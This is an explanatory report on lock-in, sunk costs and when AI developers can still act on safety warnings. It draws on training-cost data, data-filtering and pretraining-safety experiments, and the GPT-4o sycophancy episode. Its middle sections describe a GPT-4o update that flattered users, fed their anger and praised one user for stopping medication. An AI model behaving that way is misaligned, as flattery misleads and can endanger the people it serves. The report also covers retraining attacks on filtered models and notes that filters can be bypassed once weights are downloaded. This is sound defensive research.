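The economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of path dependence in 1989, having circulated an early version as the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each person has a preference, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation, defines a technology's value to a newcomer as a fixed amount plus a bonus for every existing user.

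Suppose a newcomer values two designs as follows, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people already using each:

- design A: 10 + 0.5*a*
- design B: 6 + 0.5*b*

If nobody uses either design yet, the newcomer picks A. B becomes the better choice when 6 + 0.5*b* is greater than 10 + 0.5*a*, which means *b* − *a* is greater than 8. Once B leads by more than eight users, even newcomers who prefer A choose B, so B's lead keeps growing.

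Now suppose that newcomers arrive in random order, half with these preferences and half with the reverse. If anyone facing a tie tosses a coin, one design takes over permanently after about 70 arrivals on average. A design that gets four users ahead has roughly a three-in-four chance of taking over.

After that, small incentives have little effect. When B leads by 20 users, a newcomer who prefers A still values B six points more, so a one-point subsidy for A doesn't change their choice. At a lead of 40, the gap is 16 points. Arthur concluded that small subsidies would not revive a technology that had lost, but large ones could drive out the winner. Similarly, an argument that would have persuaded a developer to choose a safer design at the start may be far too weak a year later.

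Arthur thought most real cases were simpler than the model. People adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged a typewriter's keys in the QWERTY order to stop its mechanism from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

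Arthur's model only partly fits AI. In it, users choose a technology once and never switch, but a company that buys access to a language model can move to another. Arthur also noted that if the benefits of extra users level off, both competing technologies may survive. And one AI developer can replace a design for all its customers at once, which no typist could do with the keyboard layout.

### What ties developers and customers to a model

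The benefits of using an AI model grow as more teams adopt it, partly because they share code. Teams write tools and tests for the model and correct each other's mistakes, and a replacement starts without most of that work. Staff skills have a similar effect, because engineers learn which training settings suit a design and how it tends to fail.

Changing a model can also disrupt the software customers have built around it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations whose workflows rely on an older model keep using it for a limited time while they adapt. Smaller customers face the same problem. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* (Patel, 2026), a question on a Microsoft support forum, a developer asked when a model would be retired so they could switch before a live product stopped working. Even a replacement that is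 better overall may break a customer's product if it answers in a slightly different format.

Hardware commitments limit a company's choices for longer. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing and set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A company with commitments of that size has a strong reason to prefer designs that run well on the equipment it has ordered. This is a bigger obstacle to a proposal for a different kind of system than to an objection about a model's training data.

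### What each part costs to redo

The cost of a change depends mostly on where in the system the fault lies. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model, gives an unusually clear breakdown of costs. It measures computing in GPU hours (one specialised chip running for one hour), at an assumed price of €2 each.

| Stage of training | GPU hours | Share of total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
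| Pretraining | 235,000 | 92.9% | €470,000 |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 4.7% | €24,000 |
| Training on long documents | 2,000 | 0.8% | €4,000 |
| Post-training | 4,000 | 1.6% | €8,000 |

A developer who changes an early stage has to repeat the later ones too. Redoing only this model's post-training would cost about €8,000, while starting again to correct a fault in the pretraining data would cost about €500,000.

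**Data.** Changing a dataset is cheap if no model has been trained on it yet. In an experiment described below, researchers filtered a training set in about a day and a half on 80 chips, which is 2,880 GPU hours, or about $6,000 at $2 an hour. The change becomes expensive if the developer has already trained a model on the old data and has to train it again. One fault to fix in the data is detailed knowledge that the model should never acquire, because later training can suppress such knowledge but often does not remove it.

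**Pretraining.** *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its largest model took about 56 days to train and evaluate on 1,024 chips, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Pretraining, including the mid-training and long-document stages, took about 47 of those days. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, puts the cost of the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4's. Developers also make basic choices about a model's size and internal structure at this stage, and changing them usually means a new run.

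A company that removed one kind of document and trained its model again would not have to repeat its whole research programme. Most of the computing that companies pay for in research and development goes to work other than the final training run, such as experiments, as the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. The company could reuse much of what it had learned from those experiments.

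The largest companies may also need much less time than the Olmo team did, if the commentary on GPT-6 Astra mentioned earlier is right about that model's successor. But repeating a training run would still be expensive, because their chips could not do other work during it.

**Post-training** is usually the right stage to correct how a model behaves. Anthropic, for instance, used it to correct how Claude Opus 4 responded to harmful instructions before releasing the model. Post-training took the Olmo team about nine days, or roughly a sixth of the total. That share is much larger than EngGPT2's, partly because the Olmo team ran each step several times with different settings. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, for another 21 days on 224 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, this would have cost about $226,000.

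Post-training may not always require little computing. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article from a technology consultancy, Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 took more computing than pretraining the base model. Public evidence about other companies is limited, and Epoch AI describes the data on how reinforcement learning scales as thin. But a developer who only wants to correct one tendency may not have to repeat the whole stage, so the total computing used in post-training overstates what many repairs require.

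**Outside filters.** Developers can often correct the software around a model quickly, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, though no company seems to have published the typical cost of such a repair. Filters are the best response to a new jailbreak, because the company can't retrain the model for each one. They help only while the company runs the model on its own computers, since anyone who downloads the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it without the filter.

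**Product settings** include which model a customer gets by default, which tools it can use and what tone it takes. For example, ChatGPT users can now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). Such changes need little or no training. They can fix problems with how a company offers a model, such as giving it access to a tool it does not need, but they don't change what the model has learned.

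### Filtering data before training

The main argument for early safety measures is that later ones may be shallow. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 550 billion tokens.

The researchers wanted to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, they measured this with fairly harmless questions on related subjects, such as how certain viruses spread. Their filter worked in two steps:

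1. A program looked for words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 91 percent of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need further checks.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and judged which to remove.

The full filter used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining set.

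Both versions greatly reduced the unwanted knowledge without a measurable loss of other abilities. On questions where the models could not compare possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected only after training.

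The comparison method was circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Even further training on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid it, but that training did not restore the knowledge that the filter had kept out. This is good evidence that the two methods had different effects inside the models, although their effects on behavior looked similar.

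If nobody tampered with the models, however, filtering had little advantage over circuit breaking, which did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the others. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for models that people can download and retrain. If a model stays on a company's computers and attackers can't reach the weights, a later repair may protect the public about as well.

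Filtering also failed when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer. The model could use the information, as a model with a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection.

Ten thousand steps is not much training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could easily continue for longer. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time. They took their biology material from a collection of datasets and tests that had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

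The models were small by current standards and did not work as chatbots, so the results may differ for a leading commercial system. Still, a developer asked to leave out dangerous biology papers before pretraining would add less than 1 percent to its computing bill, while one asked afterward would have to pay for the whole run again.

### When to introduce safety training

Outsiders who miss the start of pretraining may still have time to influence it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material at the start for one model, after 20 percent of the tokens for another, and after 60 percent for a third. They trained a fourth model only on safe text, without any special safety material.

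The researchers created the safety material by rewriting harmful documents to explain why the contents were dangerous, turning the worst ones into examples of refusing a request, and marking harmful passages with a special tag. In some experiments they left out the tags.

The best starting point depended on how the finished model produced its answers:

- With the standard method, which picks each word from the ten most likely ones, models that started after 20 or 60 percent were generally the safest.
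- With SafeBeam, a method that drafts several answers and drops those likely to lead to the harmful-content tag, starting immediately usually worked best.

Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning general language before it learns about safety, and that SafeBeam needs a strong link between the tag and harmful text.

The differences between the models remained after they all went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, and after the researchers trained them further on ordinary mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's safety training. After that further training, starting the safety measures 20 percent of the way through pretraining gave the best results with the standard method. Safety measures during pretraining therefore had an effect that the same post-training did not provide.

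Starting safety work early did not make the models less capable. They averaged 37.2 percent on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning when the work began immediately, 36.7 percent when it began 20 percent of the way through training, and 35.6 percent when it began 60 percent of the way through. Under the standard method, models with earlier starts also complied slightly more often with harmless requests.

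In this experiment, models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety material, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently produce a safer model, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own. A cleaner test would give every model the same amount of material at different times. Another limitation is that the models were much smaller than those now in wide use.

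With the standard method, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before post-training, which seems to contradict the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, where removing dangerous text worked well. They suggest that the results differ because the kind of fault differs. Scientific facts are precise and come from relatively few documents, so a developer can keep them out of the training data. A tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may have to see examples of harm to learn to avoid it.

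If that is right, outsiders should ask for different things at different times. A biosecurity expert who wants certain papers kept out of the training data has to ask before pretraining starts. People worried about a chatbot's manners, or about whether it would help a stalker, can still achieve a good deal halfway through pretraining and somewhat less in post-training.

### Do late corrections always cost more?

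Software engineers have long believed that mistakes become much more expensive to correct the longer they are left. The idea goes back to Barry Boehm, who reported it in 1976 and set it out in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. In his data, which came from companies such as IBM and Bell Labs, the cost of correcting a fault in a large project rose about a hundredfold even before the customer received the software.

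In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every later statement of this rule to Boehm's book or related work. They then tested the rule against records from 171 commercial projects between 2006 and 2014. Developers had logged when each fault arose, when they removed it and how long the work took.

The records showed no consistent increase in the time needed to resolve faults that were caught later. A typical fault in a project's requirements took 13 minutes to resolve when developers caught it in the first review, 33 minutes in the tests that combined different programmers' work, and 24 minutes in testing of the whole system. These times varied so much that the differences were not statistically significant. The one significant increase was for faults from the planning phase, which took about three times as long to resolve in an early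 round of testing as in the first review, far less than a hundred times as long.

Menzies and colleagues offer several possible reasons. In the 1970s, programmers used punch cards and could not test a change immediately. Modern tools make it easier to reorganise a program, and modern methods encourage developers to find risky mistakes early. Boehm had also found a flatter curve in small projects.

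The study's typical project lasted only 61 days and had a team of only six. All 171 projects used the same management method, which the employer of two of the four authors had developed and promoted. The data stop before customers began using the software, so they can't show what a fault costs after release.

The finding probably applies well to the ordinary software around a language model, such as filters, account rules and user interfaces, because engineers can edit and test it in parts. If an outsider reports a fault in this software shortly before a launch, the developer should not be able to dismiss the report just by saying that late changes are always expensive.

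Menzies and colleagues allow for an exception in work like the basic design of an aircraft carrier, where, unlike in small programs, an early mistake may still cost too much to correct. Pretraining is closer to this exception. A programmer can usually find and rewrite the lines responsible for a fault, but what a model learned from a document is spread across its parameters and can't be removed by deleting a line.

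Menzies and colleagues measured developers' working time, whereas most of the cost of retraining is computing. An engineer might need ten minutes to remove a bad source from a dataset, and the company might then need weeks to train the model again. The correction would take little time by the study's measure but would be very expensive for the company.

Acting on a complaint about training data costs much less when the developer is about to train a new model anyway, because it requires a better filter but no extra training run. A developer who says it can't afford a change now can still commit to making it in the next model.

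### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users can make a model hard to change even when its developer has a replacement. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reported that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers.

Some customers told OpenAI they needed more time to move work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model. Others preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some customers had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing responses.

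These customers were outsiders too, and they changed a release decision faster than almost anyone else described so far. They had leverage because they paid for the product and could cancel. Their request was also easy to meet, because OpenAI still had the old model and could offer it again without any training.

Their success also shows how users can work against other outsiders. OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o for being too flattering. A critic who considered a people-pleasing manner harmful would have welcomed the model's removal, but by August 2025 many customers had come to value it. Before release, the company could have made the model less eager to please without taking away something customers were used to.

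OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said the customers' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality, better support for creative work and more ways to adjust their tone. In Arthur's terms, the company made the new design more attractive to people who preferred the old one, so fewer of them lost much by switching.

By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI, but that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. That share probably understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers.

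Software developers had longer to adjust because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, which lets other companies' programs use a model, after removing it from ChatGPT. A company might have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests before it could switch, while a person who liked the old model could start talking to a new one the same day.

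## Sunk costs and the dismissal of late warnings

A developer may ignore a late finding because changing a finished model is expensive, because other people will bear the harm, or because it has already spent money on the model and is reluctant to change it. An outsider whose warning is ignored usually can't tell which reason applies, and each calls for a different response.

### Three reasons to ignore the same finding

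Suppose outside testers find a fault in a model just before its launch. Repairing it would cost the developer $4 million, and the delay would cost another $8 million.

| Choice | Cost to the developer | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault, then launch | 12 | 0 |
| Launch with the fault | 10 | 30 |

A developer that considers only its own losses will launch, because launching costs it 10 and fixing the fault costs it 12. For society as a whole, launching costs 40 and fixing costs 12, so the fault is well worth fixing. The developer has not miscalculated, and stronger evidence would not change its decision, because the figures already assume that the fault is real. It would fix the fault if it had to pay for even a tenth of the harm to others, because launching would then cost it 13.

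Sometimes a developer is right to ignore a finding. If the fault would cause other people a loss of only 1, launching would cause a total loss of 11, which is less than the 12 the repair would cost. The finding may also be mistaken. With the original figures, a developer that cared about everyone's losses would make the repair only if it thought the fault was more than 30 percent likely to be real (12 ÷ 40).

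Competition mainly affects the cost of delay. If the delay cost less than 6, the developer would fix the fault out of self-interest. Some of the 8 may be sales lost to a rival, which hurts the developer but is not a loss to society, so the public's case for the repair may be stronger than the table shows.

None of this depends on what the developer has already spent. If training the model cost 100, that money is gone whether the developer launches or fixes the model. Including it raises the total cost to 110 for launching and 112 for fixing, and the difference is still 2.

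Now suppose the developer cannot fix the fault. The model would earn 6 after its launch, but the fault would cost the developer 10. Launching therefore loses another 4, while cancelling loses nothing more. A manager who thinks, "If we cancel, we lose 100, but if we launch, we lose only 4," has counted the 100 already spent as a loss only if they cancel. The total loss is 100 if they cancel and 104 if they launch. This mistake hurts the developer as well as the public, so an outsider might be able to correct it by argument alone.

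Sunk costs give a manager a bad reason to continue a project, but not necessarily to launch it with a known fault. Someone anxious to rescue an investment of 100 might be especially willing to spend another 12 on a repair. Sunk costs therefore better explain why a manager would refuse to cancel a system than why they would refuse to fix it.

Continuing at a loss is not always a mistake either. O'Brien and Folta (2009) argue that leaving an industry is rational only when the expected losses exceed the value of keeping the option to stay. If launching the faulty model kept customers who would later be worth 5, losing 4 now could be sensible, at least for the developer.

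### Experiments on past spending

The best-known experiments are in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). Students imagined running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a faster, cheaper plane that radar could not detect either. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10 percent of the money and finish the project. Other students read that an employee had just proposed such a plane and that the company had spent nothing on it. Only 10 of those 60 wanted to spend $1 million on it.

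The students responded this way even when they were not in charge. When Arkes and Blumer described the company in the third person, 37 of 58 students still wanted it to finish the plane, compared with 2 of 37 when the company had spent nothing. In another version, students who read about past spending gave the plane a 41 percent chance of financial success on average, while the others gave it 34 percent. Past spending may therefore make people more optimistic about a project as well as more reluctant to leave it.

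But the aircraft question does not isolate the effect of past spending. Students in the first group could get a $10 million plane by spending the last $1 million, whereas those in the second group might have expected a $1 million plane to be inferior. Arkes and Blumer checked this by raising the cost of the new proposal to $10 million, and again 10 students said yes and 50 said no. That made the planes comparable, but starting the new one would cost ten times as much as finishing the other, so this version did not isolate the effect of past spending either.

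People deciding whether to keep funding a project may be influenced more by whether it is nearly finished than by how much has already been spent. *Too Close to Quit* (1998) describes studies of experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and MBA students. Their willingness to invest depended on how close a project was to completion, and the studies found no sign of a sunk-cost effect. An AI model that is almost ready has already cost a lot and needs little more spending, so an outsider could easily mistake a developer's sensible interest in the low remaining cost for an irrational attachment to past spending.

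Arkes and Blumer also tested real behaviour by randomly giving some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount and counting how many tickets each person used. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, and those with discounts used about 3.3. The difference was only just statistically significant, with fewer than 20 people in each group. There was no significant difference in the second half.

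In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) reviewed more than 160 studies of escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action. They found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent money or time.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, found that past spending shifted people's choices towards the option they had paid for by an average of 0.50 standard deviations across 100 results. For decisions about continuing a project, the average was 0.44. If willingness to continue follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.44 means that about 67 percent of people who have already spent money are more willing to continue than the average person who has not.

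This is a moderate effect, and results varied widely. Training in economics made no significant difference. The effect on decisions to continue was stronger when a long time had passed since the first investment, so it may therefore be stronger in long projects. However, most of the studies used hypothetical situations, and only three of the samples in studies of project decisions were made up of non-students who knew economics well. The review is therefore weaker evidence about executives' decisions in real companies than about students' answers to questions.

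Real money can even reverse the result. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020), participants made a first investment and then decided whether to add more to continue the project. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. The same researchers found the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* likewise describes the evidence from actual behaviour as limited and inconsistent, unlike the evidence from surveys.

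### Responsibility for the original choice

A related idea is that people defend a failing project because they chose it. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play a manager who divides money between two parts of a company. Some students made the first funding choice themselves, and others did not. Staw reported that students whose own choice had turned out badly then gave more money to the part they had chosen than students whose choice had succeeded.

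If this is right, the managers who approved a model's design may be the worst people to judge a late objection to it. But other researchers have had trouble repeating the result:

- Singer and Singer (1986) used Staw's conditions of high responsibility and bad news, and found that people reduced their funding or left it unchanged.
- Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who simply invested more in the more promising projects.
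- *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plans in advance, found partial support.

FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the 2021 failure and one other attempt, with mixed results.

The effect may occur only under certain conditions. Martens and Orzen (2021) tested it with the standard methods of experimental economics in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the original investment themselves. The effect may not appear in studies that leave out one of these conditions.

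A more useful result for outside testers comes from *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012), which reports four experiments in which people could learn more about a failing investment before deciding whether to add to it. Those responsible for the original choice were biased when they judged the information, though they had not looked mainly for good news. This bias partly explained why they invested more.

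Schultze and colleagues suggest that people can easily make their search look balanced, for instance by reading reports from both sides, but find it much harder to notice when they are finding more faults in the unwelcome report. A company could therefore hire outside testers in good faith, read everything they wrote and still give it too little weight. Giving the results to someone who had no part in the original decision might correct this, but asking for more tests would not.

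### Executives and software managers

The strongest evidence that sunk costs affect experienced executives comes from company mergers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied deals in which the buyer had agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the whole stock market rose after the agreement but before the deal closed, the buyer paid more for reasons unrelated to the business it was buying. That extra cost should not have affected how long the buyer kept the business.

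But companies with a cost change at the 75th percentile later sold the business at a rate 8 to 9 percent lower than those at the 25th. The effect appeared mainly while the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in office, which fits the idea that people find it hard to abandon their own choices. Market movements set the extra cost almost at random, so buyers' better knowledge of the business probably doesn't explain the effect. The effect is modest, though, and most of these executives' decisions would have been the same without it.

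Software managers also have a reputation for continuing projects too long. Desai and Chulkov, in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, describe escalation as common in information-systems projects, many of which exceed their budgets and deadlines. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments and found a large sunk-cost effect, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology. This finding is relevant to AI, but the same doubts about hypothetical questions apply.

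Researchers use the term "deaf effect" for cases where a manager hears bad news about a software project and continues as before. The term describes the behavior without explaining it. The manager may have already accounted for the reported risk, may distrust the messenger, or may be unable to bear wasting years of work.

Amsterdam's Smart Check project shows how hard these explanations are to separate. The team wanted to keep refining the model after its disappointing pilot, as one would expect if people defend their own work. But they also knew the model best and may have sincerely thought they could correct the bias. The official above them cancelled the project despite the money already spent.

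### Two Dutch railways

A late warning is least likely to succeed when the people in charge have privately made up their minds. In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) looked for the point at which this happened in two Dutch rail projects. The Betuweroute is a freight line, about 160 kilometres long, from the port of Rotterdam to the rest of Europe. HSL-South is the Dutch part of a high-speed line to Brussels and Paris.

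The formal decision to build both lines came in 1996. Cantarelli and colleagues put the real decision in 1992, when the government began a special planning procedure for each. They argue that turning back was no longer realistic after that. Each project's apparent cost overrun depends heavily on which date is used.

| Railway | Final cost | Overrun since 1996 (formal decision) | Overrun since 1992 (real decision) |
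|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €4.66 billion | 12.7% | 64.6% |
| HSL-South | €7.17 billion | 110% | 404% |

These percentages imply that the estimated cost of HSL-South rose from about €1.4 billion in 1992 to €3.4 billion in 1996, before the formal decision, and the government went ahead anyway. The plans may have changed too, so the two estimates may not be for exactly the same railway.

Ministers also received warnings that the Betuweroute might be unnecessary. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, the government's economic forecaster, found that existing routes had more capacity than expected, so the country could build the line in phases. The decision-makers did not take this into account or fully consider sending more freight by river and canal. After public criticism, the cabinet ordered more research into whether the railway was necessary, but continued the planning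 procedure at the same time.

Outsiders could still change some details, but critics who wanted to reopen the decision to build did not succeed. Antwerp became a stop on the high-speed route because of public pressure, and discussion continued about whether the freight line should cross one canal by bridge or tunnel.

Cantarelli and colleagues attribute this partly to sunk costs, which before 1996 consisted mainly of time. They also cite politicians' need to justify earlier choices, a focus on one solution and the early exclusion of alternatives. Some of these causes are not errors in the sense of the worked example. For instance, the Netherlands had agreements with neighbouring countries about the railways, and breaking them could have done real harm. The researchers also looked for signs of lock-in in two troubled projects. A comparison with railways that governments cancelled would show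 whether those signs predict a refusal to stop.

Some commitments are deliberate. A parliamentary inquiry found that the Dutch cabinet chose the 1992 procedure for the Betuweroute partly because it would make the decision harder to reverse. Arkes and Blumer quote an American nuclear industry executive who hoped to start building new plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they protested the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Even an official who ignored the money already spent would then have a reason to finish, because the remaining cost would be low.

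AI developers can also make the real decision before the formal one. A company may formally approve a launch after the last safety test, but by then it may have promised the model to customers and booked the computing power to run it. Testers who report in the final week would then be commenting on a decision made months earlier, like critics of the Betuweroute in 1995. The dates of those commitments would be more useful to them than the official approval date.

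### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a late warning that it overruled. The company released an update to GPT-4o over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites reports that the model praised one user's decision to stop taking medication.

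According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

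OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive reactions from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, feedback from users and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers worked for OpenAI, so the case shows how a company weighs a late warning, not how it treats outsiders. An outside tester with the same vague concern would probably have had less influence.

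The weakness of the evidence best explains the decision. The testers' description, "slightly off", was hard to act on, and they had no number to set against the A/B results. In the worked example, even a developer that cared about everyone's losses would launch if it put the chance of a real fault below 30 percent. Someone at OpenAI who read the testers' comments and the favourable results could reasonably have put the chance of a serious problem below that.

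However, the evidence was weak partly because of how OpenAI had chosen to test. People tend to like flattery, so a model could do well in an A/B test by flattering them. The test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably helped cause the problem. If a flattering update and a good one are equally likely to win such a test, winning it is no evidence that the update is good. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison considered the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

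Competition is a less well-supported explanation. Georgetown Law points to departures from OpenAI's safety teams in the previous year and to the Financial Times report, two weeks before the launch, that the company had shortened its safety tests. These suggest that the company was in a hurry, but they do not show that anyone rushed this update. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so it had no public launch date to meet. Competition may have mattered more earlier, by giving the company a reason to train and judge its model on how much users liked it.

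Sunk cost is the weakest of the three explanations. Holding back the update would have wasted some relatively cheap post-training. After the launch, OpenAI had invested even more in the update, including its reputation, and still withdrew it within days. People who are strongly attached to what they have already spent don't usually give up so quickly. But OpenAI could withdraw the update easily because the previous version was still available, so we can't tell from this case what it would have done if it had needed to retrain the whole model.

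The people who had worked on the update may still have had a subtler bias, judging the testers' remarks more critically than the A/B results, as the responsible participants did in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues. OpenAI does not say who made the decision or how they argued about it.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for flattery before launches. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. This would address the problem of weak evidence, because testers would no longer need a measurement to be taken seriously. By the end of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, the company had not arranged independent verification of its corrections.

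### Records that would reveal sunk-cost reasoning

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch contains no direct evidence of sunk-cost reasoning, and a company's public statement is an unlikely place to find any. Politicians are sometimes more open about it. In 1981 Senator Jeremiah Denton defended an unfinished American waterway by saying that to end a project after investing $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Even so, Denton may have supported the waterway for other reasons and found this argument convenient. The case for expecting sunk-cost reasoning at AI companies is mostly indirect, based on how students, executives and governments have behaved.

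The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in late 2026 do not settle the question either, because a company may delay a model to save its investment. Decisions about whether to cancel a model would be more informative.

Georgetown Law's brief, written by four former technology officials at American regulators and the Justice Department, lists questions about the GPT-4o update that internal records could answer. They include what the company knew about flattery beforehand, who approved the launch, what score the model needed to pass and what happened to reports from testers. The answers would show whether the warning reached the people in charge, but would reveal sunk-cost reasoning only if those people had also written down why they went ahead.

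A useful record would therefore list the expected future costs and benefits of each option, who estimated them and when. If the estimates favoured cancelling and the company continued, investigators could look for the reason. They could also check whether the company had set a standard in advance and lowered it after the model failed to meet it. Since past spending can make people more optimistic, investigators would need to compare the estimates with those of someone who had not worked on the model.

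A single document is unlikely to prove that past spending influenced a decision, because managers can leave it out of a memo and still be thinking about it. Patterns across many projects would be harder to disguise. Researchers could check whether new managers cancel inherited projects more often than the managers who started them.

They could also adapt Guenzel's method. The price of rented computing sometimes changes during a project, which can make one model much more expensive than another for reasons unrelated to its quality. If companies were less likely to abandon models that had unexpectedly cost more, even when remaining costs and test results were similar, that would be good evidence that sunk costs affected their decisions.

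## Legal and contractual power to stop or delay a system

A legal permit requirement can stop a launch even if a manager who is attached to the project ignores warnings. As the environmental evidence suggested, such a requirement can also affect decisions made long before the review.

### Why a late refusal can change an early design

Suppose a regulator's refusal would cost a developer $500 million in lost sales, and the developer could remove the grounds for refusal at the design stage for $30 million. If the developer puts the chance of refusal at 10 percent, its expected loss is 0.1 × 500, or $50 million, so the change is worth making. At 2 percent the expected loss is only $10 million, and the developer will leave the design alone. In general, a developer adapts in advance when

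*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the regulator stops the project, *L* is the loss if that happens and *C* is the cost of adapting. In this example the break-even chance is 6 percent (30 ÷ 500), so a regulator could approve nine projects out of ten and still cause a lot of early change.

The formula assumes that the change removes the whole risk. A change that only cut the chance of refusal from 10 to 5 percent would save the developer $25 million on average, which is less than the change costs. A power to delay is much weaker than a power to refuse. A developer that would lose $50 million from a delay would pay for the change only if it thought a delay was more than 60 percent likely.

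A developer may also prefer to wait and make the repair only if the regulator demands it. If there is a 10% chance of that and a late repair would cost $200 million, waiting costs $20 million on average, less than the $30 million needed to make the repair now. Waiting stops being cheaper once the late repair costs more than $300 million. The threat of refusal should therefore have the most effect on early decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as the choice of training data, and much less on the choice of a filter that engineers can replace in a week.

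The developer also has to know what would satisfy the regulator. Suppose there are three possible changes, each costing $30 million, and only one would prevent a refusal. A developer who guesses has a one-in-three chance of saving $50 million. That chance is worth about $17 million, less than the cost of the change, so the developer won't make it. If the regulator says in advance which change it wants, the developer can spend $30 million to save $50 million. If the regulator had no power to refuse, the same advice would save the developer nothing, and the developer would need some other reason to follow it.

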